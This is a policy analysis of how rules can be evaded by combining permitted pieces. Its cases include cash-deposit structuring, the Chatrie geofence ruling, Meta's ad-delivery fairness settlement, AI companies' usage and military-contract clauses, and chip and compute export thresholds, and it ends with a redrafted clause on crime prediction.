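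The rule was too easy to use against people who had earned their money legally. Prosecutors don't have to show that the money came from crime, and the government could seize an account without charging its owner. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and made frequent small deposits. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of such cases and found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten where it could identify the source. The IRS had already promised to stop most seizures of legally earned money, and in 2019 Congress wrote that limit into law.

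An adding-up rule is appealing for permitted scores because, in the hypothetical town, each flag stayed below the threshold of 19, but any two independent flags together far exceeded it.

Evidence is harder to add than money, though. Two deposits of $9,000 always make $18,000, but the combined strength of two flags depends on how much they overlap. In the overlapping example, the place and route flags together multiplied the odds by only 16.5, so the pair would still pass. An inspector can't work this out from the separate scores, so somebody has to join the data, which is the step that worries the regulator.

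The bank also knows whose money it is counting, whereas the information behind scores may be split among several parties. One company might supply the map, another might hold the license plate records, and an officer might combine them on a notepad. None of them would see the full combined result unless the rule required one of them to calculate it.

### Three names from a circle on a map

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the police started with a place and had no suspect. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, and a camera showed him apparently talking on a phone. Officers obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its phone location records for a circle with a radius of 150 metres.

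Google first supplied location data without names for 19 people who had been in the circle during the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of them, and Google sent two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. The officers then chose three, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. Of the three, the federal government charged only Chatrie.

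On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion repeats a line from a 1967 wiretapping case, that the amendment "protects people, not places". The warrant named only a circular area and a time, but this did not affect Chatrie's rights, because the records showed where he had been. It also did not matter that the police had asked for only two hours of data or that Google held it.

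Under this approach, the authorities have to justify a search in advance. Officers normally need a warrant, and to get one they must describe the search precisely and persuade a magistrate that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The person searched can later ask a court to exclude the evidence.

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. The warrant contained almost no guidance on how officers should narrow 19 people to nine and then to three. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the last two steps were unlawful. Those steps turned a place into a list of people, so the part of the case most relevant to proxy reconstruction is still undecided.

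Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie chose to turn on Google's location service, and that people who hand information to a business have traditionally lost their constitutional protection for it. He also argued that two hours of data centred on a credit union, a public place, fell far short of the complete record of a person's life that had troubled the Court in an earlier case. The majority replied that Google's prompts had hardly explained what people were agreeing to, and that the two-hour records showed visits to private homes, a school and a hospital.

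Alito also asks why phone locations should have more protection than bank records, which police can still get without a warrant and which may reveal a visit to a psychiatrist just as clearly. This is a good objection, and the majority didn't fully answer it. It also matters in practice, because *Chatrie* wouldn't obviously have helped Kyle Olson, the driver whom police stopped in Montana after a Border Patrol analyst studied his finances.

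Alito adds that the decision will probably change nothing for Chatrie. Courts usually admit evidence if officers relied in good faith on a warrant later found invalid. The trial judge had already done so here, despite finding that the warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says that this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply again.

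Geofence warrants are already partly obsolete. Google received more than 11,000 of them in 2020, but in July 2025 it moved the location records onto users' own devices and says it can no longer answer such requests. That change may protect more people than the judgment does. But other apps still collect locations, and according to NC Criminal Law, the ruling will probably apply to them. It is less clear whether it applies when police ask a search company who typed certain words.

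### The same officer under each rule

None of these rules clearly covers the officer with the burglary map and the electoral roll:

| Rule | Trigger | Who must prove what | Does it cover the officer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use (paragraph 213) | An AI system uses a place's score to profile a person | The regulator must show that the AI system made the assessment | Probably not, because he made the link himself |
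| Heavy reliance (SCHUFA) | Others rely heavily on an automated score about a person | The person must show reliance, then the scorer must show an exception | No, because the score is about a street |
| Ethnic discrimination (Danish housing) | Worse treatment because of ethnic origin, or an unjustified disadvantage for an ethnic group | The person must show facts that suggest discrimination, then the other side must disprove it | Only if ethnic origin affected the map or his choice, and the law covers policing |
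| Purpose (reverse targeting) | A permitted target is a pretext | Overseers must show the real purpose | Only if the police made the map in order to find residents |
| Adding up (cash deposits) | The total exceeds a limit, or someone splits it to stay below | Prosecutors must show knowledge and intent, but the bank's duty to add requires no motive | Yes, if the rule treated the map and the roll as one assessment |
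| Personal data (*Chatrie*) | The authorities obtain private records about a person | Police must show probable cause beforehand | Probably not, because names and addresses on a voter roll aren't private in the same way |

A rule on later use could cover the officer if it applied to anyone who uses a place's score to single out a resident, with or without AI. The AI Act is poorly suited to such a rule because it regulates AI systems, so the rule would have to go into police law. It would also need a record of when and why the officer opened the electoral roll. Without one, a resident who complained would have to prove what the officer was thinking, just as overseers do with reverse targeting.

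## Does it work better to ban an input or to measure the result?

An *input rule* bans a system from using certain information, such as race or a postcode. Article 5(1)(d) works partly this way, because the same prediction about someone can be lawful or banned depending on the information behind it. An *outcome rule* limits how uneven the results may be. A regulator who can't trace every step from a burglary map to a resident could still apply an outcome rule by counting whom the police stop.

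Facebook's advertising system is a rare case in which Americans tried both approaches. In 2019 the company agreed to a rule on inputs for housing, job and credit ads, and in 2022 the US Justice Department added a rule on results for housing ads.

### Taking away age, gender and postcode

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audience. Civil rights groups, a trade union and individual workers then brought five legal actions, which Facebook settled in March 2019. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit had to use a separate portal. There they could not target people by age, gender, zip code (the American postcode) or interests that appeared to relate to race or religion. They could still choose a location,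 but only with a radius of at least 15 miles, which covers about 700 square miles and is usually too big to pick out one segregated neighbourhood.

The settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audience. An advertiser gives the tool a list of people, such as its current customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. The replacement, Special Ad Audience, no longer used gender, age, religious views, zip codes or membership of Facebook groups.

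These terms covered how an advertiser chooses an audience, but not *ad delivery*, the process by which Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) aimed several job ads at an identical audience and found that delivery skewed who saw them by gender and race. In the most extreme cases, the people shown ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those shown ads for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female, and those shown ads for jobs at taxi companies were 75% Black.

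Part of the skew came from Facebook's predictions about who would find each ad relevant. Budget size also mattered, because competition from other advertisers makes some users more expensive to reach. The researchers ran their ads before the new limits took effect that December, but the limits probably wouldn't have changed the result, since the skew didn't come from the advertiser's choices.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave the old tool and its replacement the same lists, deliberately skewed by gender, age or race. Both tools reproduced the skew in the audiences they produced.

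For race, Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how many people on large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina ended up in each audience. When they started from 10,000 Black voters, the old tool's audience contained 61% of the Black voters on the lists and 16% of the white voters. The new tool's audiences were skewed only slightly less. The researchers call the racial results suggestive, because most people in these audiences probably lived outside North Carolina and their race was unknown.

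Removing the traits made little difference, presumably because the remaining data contained some of the same information. The Dutch police may have had the same problem after they dropped the "non-Western" variable from their crime map.

The 2019 settlement stopped landlords from excluding women or a particular zip code by ticking a box. An input rule is well suited to preventing that kind of deliberate choice, but the settlement did much less about patterns that the software could find again by itself.

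### Measuring who sees the ad

The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, on 21 June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The *Settlement Agreement* (2022) kept the 2019 limits on targeting and made Meta stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. It also added the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS), which measures how the people who see an ad differ from those eligible to see it and tries to reduce the difference.

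The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more. For each housing ad, Meta calculates:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the difference between the group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's views

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the views and women get 60%, the variance is 10%. To close the gap, Meta would have to move 10% of all views from women to men.

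*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system tries to do that. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an instant auction. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality rating. VRS raises or lowers the bid to steer views towards groups that have seen too little of the ad.

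Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from their surnames and where they live, much as the CFPB does for loan applicants. It counts a user as belonging to a group if the estimated probability reaches 50%, and it uses only group totals, with random noise added. The outcome rule therefore made Meta estimate a trait that the input rule was meant to keep advertisers from using.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The targets rose in stages. This table combines the first reporting period with the latest one covered in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with more than 1,000 views:

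| Variance limit | First period: target | First period: achieved | May–August 2024: target | May–August 2024: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, made its own calculations, which matched Meta's to the decimal place. The match is only limited confirmation, because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied. It had no records of individual views, so it tested Meta's method on invented data. In those tests the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for estimating race, although Guidehouse considered the threshold reasonable.

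### What the outside audit found

Imana and colleagues could run their test without Meta's cooperation because anyone can buy an ad. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. They avoided real housing ads because Meta's rules require advertisers to label those.

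The researchers also needed to know the race of the people who saw the ads. Meta doesn't report this, so they inferred it from region, a form of proxy reconstruction. They built their audience from North Carolina's voter register, taking only Black voters from some media regions and only white voters from others. Meta's count of views by region then gave them a count by race.

VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. It had less room to reduce the variance by gender, which was under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without VRS. The test is slightly circular, because the researchers estimated the eligible audience from the average of the VRS ads. But their estimate was 42% Black, and a separate check of which voters had matching accounts gave 43%, so this probably didn't distort the results much.

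However, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The ads in each pair went to separate audiences so they wouldn't compete with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers could explain some of the drop in reach and rise in cost.

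Meta also chose to use VRS for job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. The audit found that it had much less effect on these ads. The hair product ad got about 60 to 65% of its views from Black users without VRS, 43 to 44% when labelled as a housing ad, and 55 to 60% when labelled as a job or credit ad. This comes from a single ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets had more effect than the use of VRS alone.

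The agreed metric has gaps too. It counts views, not people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as equal. It also counts ads equally, whatever their size. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues show only that the settlement would have allowed this, not that Meta did it.

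They also tried splitting a $20 budget equally among four separate ads, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This simpler method generally reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. But it requires someone to target ads by race and gender, which the 2019 settlement forbade advertisers to do, so a strict input rule can rule out the cheapest way to achieve an equal result.

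### After June 2026

The Justice Department said court oversight of the settlement would last until 27 June 2026. No extension seems to have been announced, so Meta is probably no longer bound to meet the targets. It could still be running VRS voluntarily, but outsiders would have to run test ads to find out, since there would be no reviewer's reports. The input rule may have lasted longer. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* pages for developers still referred to audience restrictions for housing and job ads in June 2026.

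The federal government is unlikely to seek a similar deal soon. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order against *disparate-impact liability*, the principle that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal results. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), argues that the principle violates equal treatment because it pushes organisations to rebalance results by race. This is a serious objection to VRS, which adjusts advertisers' bids to alter the racial mix of an audience. A defender would reply that Meta's algorithm had already altered that mix.

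The Justice Department's complaint also accused Meta of deliberately classifying users by race and sex, so the case never rested on unequal results alone. Plaintiffs can also sue under other laws. In 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. let a lawsuit over racial skew in Meta's college ads go ahead under the city's consumer protection law, without deciding whether Meta had discriminated. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, sees such consumer protection laws as a substitute for federal enforcement.

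### Could police meet the same conditions?

On this evidence, measuring the result changed it much more than removing inputs did. The comparison is imperfect because Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how a tool builds an audience, while Imana and colleagues tested ad delivery within one. No one has tested the outcome rule alone, because the old limits on targeting stayed in place. VRS also depended on estimates of race, an agreed metric and an outside reviewer, and a police force would need something similar.

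The reviewer is the easiest of these to arrange. American courts have supervised settlements with police departments. However, Mark and Meckler (2025) report in *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet* that the administration is undoing settlements based on disparate impact, a principle the government has also used in policing. A reviewer would need a record of every stop, including those that led to no arrest. Nobody outside the police can arrange identical patrols, but a force could alternate patrols between areas, as Pittsburgh did, and let the reviewer compare the stops.

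The availability of ethnicity data would depend on the country. Police in England and Wales record the ethnicity of people they search, while French and German police generally keep no such statistics. Estimating ethnicity from surnames would be harder in these countries than in the United States, where the method relies on census tables of names and race.

The metric is the hardest condition to meet, because it isn't clear who the "eligible audience" for a police stop is. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a street's residents, 40% of the people walking there in the evening and 50% of the people whom officers stop. The variance is 30% if the comparison is with residents, which is three times the looser limit for housing ads, but 10% if it is with passers-by, which just passes. A police chief might prefer a comparison with people who behaved suspiciously, but the officers themselves decide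 who those people are.

Small numbers would make any such metric noisy. The settlement ignored ads with fewer than 300 views. If officers stopped 20 passers-by on that street at random, the variance would exceed 10% by chance about one time in four. With 300 stops that would almost never happen, but one patrol area might take years to reach 300. A limit could work for a whole city but be of little use for a particular street.

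Police can also equalise a result in a harmful way. If officers stop 60 people from the minority and 40 others, they can bring the minority's share down to 40% by stopping 50 more people from the majority. The variance by passers-by falls to zero, but officers made the extra stops only to change the figure. Any outcome rule for policing would therefore have to limit the variance and also either limit the number of stops or require enough of them to uncover an offence.

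Even a well-designed group metric wouldn't protect one person from being singled out. Suppose officers make 100 stops on the same street, and 40 of them are of the same man, the only member of the minority they stop. The variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of views, but that would make matters worse here, because the man would be one of 61 people stopped and the minority would appear to get too little police attention. A reviewer would notice him only by counting how many times officers had stopped each person.

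## What does this teach about writing restrictions on what AI systems may do?

A *capability restriction* is a rule that limits what an AI system can do or what people may use it for. Anyone who writes one has to choose a unit to regulate, as the drafters of Article 5(1)(d) did. The unit might be one use of a model, one chip, one training run, one company or one type of training data. People can then obey the rule for every unit and still combine permitted units into something the rule was meant to prevent.

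### What customers may predict

AI companies publish usage policies that restrict what customers may do with a model. These policies matter for crime prediction because a police force could build a forecasting tool on a general-purpose model instead of buying specialised software.

*Usage policies* (2026) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in force since 20 November, comes closest to the EU's wording. It forbids predicting the risk of "an individual committing a criminal offense" if the prediction is based "solely" on personal traits or profiling. OpenAI has also copied the gap in the EU's ban, which doesn't cover a burglary forecast for a street because that isn't about an individual.

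Another OpenAI clause forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and lists profiling as an example. It doesn't contain the word "solely", so on a literal reading it is stricter than the clause about crime, but it still covers only individuals. Places fall under a separate rule, which requires OpenAI's approval for any use of its services in law enforcement. A police force would therefore need approval to make a burglary map, whatever unit the map scored.

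An approval rule can catch uses that no drafter thought of, but how much it restricts depends on what the company approves. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into "case law". It promises to share those precedents within the company but doesn't promise to publish them, so outsiders may never learn whether it has approved a crime map.

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists predictive policing as an example of targeting or tracking "a person or their property" without consent. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document. One could read the example as a ban on all predictive policing, including street forecasts. One could also argue that an example can't be broader than the rule it illustrates, and that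 a street forecast doesn't track anyone.

A separate clause makes the broader reading more plausible. It forbids customers from using Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement", and where to send a patrol is arguably such a decision. But the decisions the clause lists, such as whether to investigate, charge or arrest, are mostly about particular people.

The policy's word "property" includes cars, so the policy covers software that follows one car's journeys even if the software never looks up the driver. This is clearer than the European Commission's description of plate readers as "vehicle-focused", which leaves room to argue that such software assesses only the car.

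Anthropic's current tracking clause also doesn't mention groups, whereas an older clause covered gathering information on "an individual or group" in order to track or target them. The company may not have intended a change. It said in its *Usage policy update* that an earlier rewording of its law enforcement rules didn't change what was allowed or forbidden. Even so, a tool that watches a neighbourhood's immigrant community as a whole is harder to fit under the current wording, "a person". Anthropic's ban on discrimination does cover groups, but only those that share a protected attribute such as religion or ethnicity.

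Anthropic permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless someone uses it for a purpose that its surveillance section forbids. Neither of the other two policies restricts later use in this way. Under this rule, a customer could map burglaries but couldn't then use the map to choose a resident to watch. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing that, because police might make the choice at the station, long after Claude had finished the map. The company may also agree to different terms with government customers, who are the most likely buyers of such maps.

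Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It has no clause on crime prediction, places or groups.

| Use by a police force | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking named residents by their risk of offending | Banned | Banned if based solely on traits or profiling, otherwise needs approval | Not mentioned |
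| Burglary forecast for a street | Unclear | Needs approval | Not mentioned |
| Following one car's journeys without consent | Banned | Needs approval | Banned if it amounts to tracking the driver |
| Totals for a group or crowd | Allowed unless used for a banned purpose | Needs approval | Not mentioned |

### Surveillance by purchase

A 2026 dispute over US military contracts raised much the same problem. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. If a supplier accepts such a clause, only the law limits how the department may use its AI.

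Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive explains why the law wasn't enough for the second (Amodei, 2026). He points out that American agencies can lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anybody's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

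Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei said some of it was legal. Both statements can be true if the government doesn't count analyzing purchased records as surveillance.

OpenAI signed a contract instead, and its published wording shows that what a restriction covers can depend on how it describes the data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published on 28 February, had a clause against "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that this wording didn't prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. On 2 March OpenAI published another clause that forbids deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of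 Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The addition appears to close the gap Amodei had described, but the published excerpts don't define "identifiable". A few known points in a location trace are usually enough to single out a phone record, so a trace with no name attached is arguably identifiable. An agency could reply that the trace isn't identifiable until somebody identifies the person.

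The amended contract also forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks how those words apply to Americans whose data turn up incidentally in a large collection. Section 702's ban on reverse targeting didn't stop the FBI from searching for Americans in messages that agencies had collected for another reason. "Tracking" and "monitoring" also suggest watching someone over time, so they might not cover a single search for everyone who was near a building one evening.

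OpenAI backs up the wording by supplying the models only through the cloud, running its own automated checks, and having staff with security clearances involved in the work. This lets it see more of how its models are used than a company that only publishes a policy can. To enforce the clause on purchased data, though, its checks would have to detect where a data set came from.

Vague limits also create problems for the customer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether the software will be available, which is unclear if a clause forbids "mass" surveillance without defining it.

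The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancelled its contracts. A federal judge in California set the designation aside on 27 August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a designation made under a separate statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. These cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they are unlikely to settle what a surveillance clause should cover.

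The president has made such clauses harder to obtain. A memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). OpenAI's clause may survive because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and so can be read as adding no limits beyond those laws. Read that way, the clause would do almost nothing to prevent surveillance that is already lawful.

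### Adding up chips

The US Commerce Department ran into the same problem with its October 2022 restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

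Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 and met the limit on data exchange exactly. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score, but its link was slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally export A800s, and buyers could still connect thousands of them.

The department's revision of October 2023 dropped the limit on link speed. By itself, that would have left buyers free to use a larger number of chips that each scored just under 4,800. So the department added a second measure:

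performance density = processing score ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Dividing a chip into smaller ones doesn't change its density, which is its score divided by its area. A chip of 800 square millimetres with a score of 4,800 has a density of 6. If a manufacturer splits the design into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 and still has a density of 6. The revised rule puts chips that score at least 1,600 in the strictest category if their density is 5.92 or more, so all three would need a licence. To get below that density, the manufacturer would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

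The rule still exempts any chip that scores less than 1,600, whatever its density. Chips could also fall between its categories. Nvidia's H20 scored about 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just under the next limits, which were a score of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. Its memory was faster than that of the more powerful H100, and fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model. The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to let sales resume that summer.

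The department kept the density measure when it changed the rules again in January 2026. Instead of presuming refusal, officials would now consider licence applications for China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new rule also capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers. This restricts the total quantity shipped, which a limit on a single chip cannot do.

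Performance density works because processing power adds up fairly predictably. Nobody has an equivalent for crime scores, because two flags on the same person may overlap.

### Training runs and the companies behind them

Other laws count computation instead of chips. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Recital 111 of the Act includes computation used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data in the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold just by dividing the work into stages.

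In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some of the most capable models in the world, which it was meant to identify. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

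Legislators could keep lowering the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to cover the same ability. The lower limit would also cover weaker models from many smaller developers. A defender of the threshold can reply that developers can calculate a model's operations before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it. The EU uses both criteria by setting a threshold and letting the Commission designate a model below it if the model's capabilities warrant it.

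In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose instead to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI. The law would apply to a company based on a fact about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Its duties could then cover everything it does, including its use of models that are only internal, the security of its research, and several training runs that each fall below a threshold.

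California's rules are partly company-based. They place the heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A purely company-based rule would drop the second condition.

The most serious objection to a rule based on spending is that it would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, which is a particular risk if the company can adapt one that a larger company has already released. Companies can also split up to stay under the limit. If the limit were $1 billion a year, two sister companies that spent $600 million each would both be under it unless the law counted them together, as California does with revenue. Large spending may also have little to do with danger. A carmaker could spend billions on driving software and face rules meant for general-purpose models, unless the law said which research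 counts. Defining research narrowly enough to exclude the carmaker would bring back some of the arguments about models that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

### Removing training data

The Chinese company Moonshot tried an input rule on its own model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material erased about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

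The rest presumably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Similarly, when Facebook took gender and postcodes out of its audience tool, the tool produced nearly the same audiences. An attacker can also sometimes divide a restricted task into parts that are each permitted, so a model that lacks some specialised knowledge may still be useful to them.

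Removing the data may still be useful. A single score doesn't show whether the lost 9.5 points were on easy tasks or on the most dangerous ones. When a company lets people download its models, removing data also has an advantage over a usage policy, because the change stays in the model no matter who runs it. Someone with enough skill and data could retrain the model, but that takes more work than ignoring a policy.

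### A redrafted clause

OpenAI's clause on predicting individuals' crimes is a good one to redraft because it is short and has the same gap as Article 5(1)(d). A longer version might read:

1. Nobody may use the system to predict whether an individual will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personal traits.
2. Nobody may use a crime score for a place, route, company or group as a reason to stop, search, watch or investigate an individual, unless verifiable facts already connect that individual to a crime.
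3. Nobody may produce a crime score for a residential area with fewer than 200 residents, or for a route with fewer than 200 regular users.
4. Nobody may join a crime score to a register of residents, vehicles or company officers, except to investigate a reported crime or to audit compliance with these rules.
5. The user must record every score, every such join, and every stop, search or investigation that follows from a score, and must let an independent auditor inspect the records.

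The first rule is the existing ban, and the other four add to it. A company could write all five into its contract with a police force, perhaps as a condition of approval. A published policy would be weaker because it gives the company no access to police records. Lawmakers could instead put the rules into police law, where they would also bind officers who don't use AI.

The second rule would cover an officer who looks up residents on a high-scoring street and picks one to watch. Its effect depends on whether an old conviction counts as a fact that connects someone to a crime. If it does, police could still pick anyone on that street who has a record. Otherwise, they may lose much of the offender-focused tactic that produced the largest fall in violence in Philadelphia's 2010 experiment. The rule would also stop customs officers from searching a sole trader's container because of its route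 alone, although Recital 42 allows trafficking routes to be used to predict where drugs are. A drafter could exempt cargo without losing much protection for people.

Drafters could go further and hold vendors responsible for foreseeable misuse, as the EU's new bans on sexual images do. Few vendors would then risk selling crime maps, because anyone can foresee that an officer might look up who lives on a flagged street.

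The minimum of 200 in the third rule is arbitrary, but any such minimum would require larger areas where fewer people live. A 500-foot block in a dense district, with about 230 residents, would meet it. In a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the same block holds about 46. A square there would need to be about 320 metres on a side, more than four times the block's area, and patrols would spend much of their time on quiet streets. The Dutch squares, 125 metres on a side, would be too small even in the denser district.

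A minimum size doesn't prevent comparing overlapping areas to isolate the few people who are in only one of them, so the police would also have to keep the boundaries fixed. The rule for routes would stop the police from scoring a single car's journeys, including those of real smugglers. The third rule deliberately leaves out companies because most EU businesses are so small that a minimum of 200 would end most fraud scoring, much of which uses transactions rather than the owner's traits.

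The limit on linkage would also remove some harmless uses. A council couldn't combine a burglary map with the electoral roll to write to residents and offer them better locks, though it could put a leaflet through every door. Without the exception for audits, the fourth rule would block the best check on the system, comparing old forecasts with the addresses of people later convicted. Drafters would need to define a join by what the user learns, because an agency left to decide what counts as a search may leave some out, as the FBI did with its filter.

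Keeping records is probably the addition that takes the least work. Police in Pittsburgh made more than 24,000 patrols during the year-long trial, and logging them all would take about 400 hours at one minute each. An auditor could then check a random sample. If 2% of the recorded joins were improper, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them 87% of the time. The same records could show how often officers stopped each person.

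But the log would list people the police had suspected, and someone could misuse or steal it. The force would have to restrict access and delete entries once the auditor had finished with them. An officer breaking the rules could also leave a join out of the log, so the registers would have to record searches automatically. Even so, the fifth rule should come first, because without records nobody could prove a breach of the second or the fourth.

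### The case for keeping the clause narrow

Before selling a product, a supplier can check it against OpenAI's existing sentence. The longer clause would require the supplier to know what counts as a reason, a regular user and a verifiable fact, and reasonable lawyers would disagree about all three. When the penalty is as large as the AI Act's €35 million, cautious companies will also give up lawful uses that are close to what is banned. Anthropic found that exceptions in its older law enforcement rules "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted", and it replaced them with simpler wording.

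A narrow rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can often tell from the software and its inputs whether a system ranks people by their traits. To enforce the second rule, the inspector has to establish why an officer stopped someone. If inspectors can rarely do that, the public may believe in a protection that hardly exists, and honest police forces will bear burdens that others avoid. Broad rules can also catch the wrong people. For example, the government used the law against splitting cash deposits to seize a restaurant owner's legal earnings.

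These are good reasons to keep the first rule separate and attach the heaviest penalties to it alone. They are weaker reasons to make it the only rule, because a clear rule is also clear to people looking for a way around it. Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule, without breaking it or disputing its meaning, by designing a chip that met only one of the rule's two numerical thresholds.

A legislature could put the other four rules into a code that a regulator revises every year. The usual response to a first breach would be an order to correct the practice. Vague words would then do less damage, and the regulator could change the minimum of 200 if it turned out to be wrong. The drawback is that the regulator could also relax such numbers, as the Commerce Department did when it made chips scoring up to 21,000 eligible for case-by-case approval.
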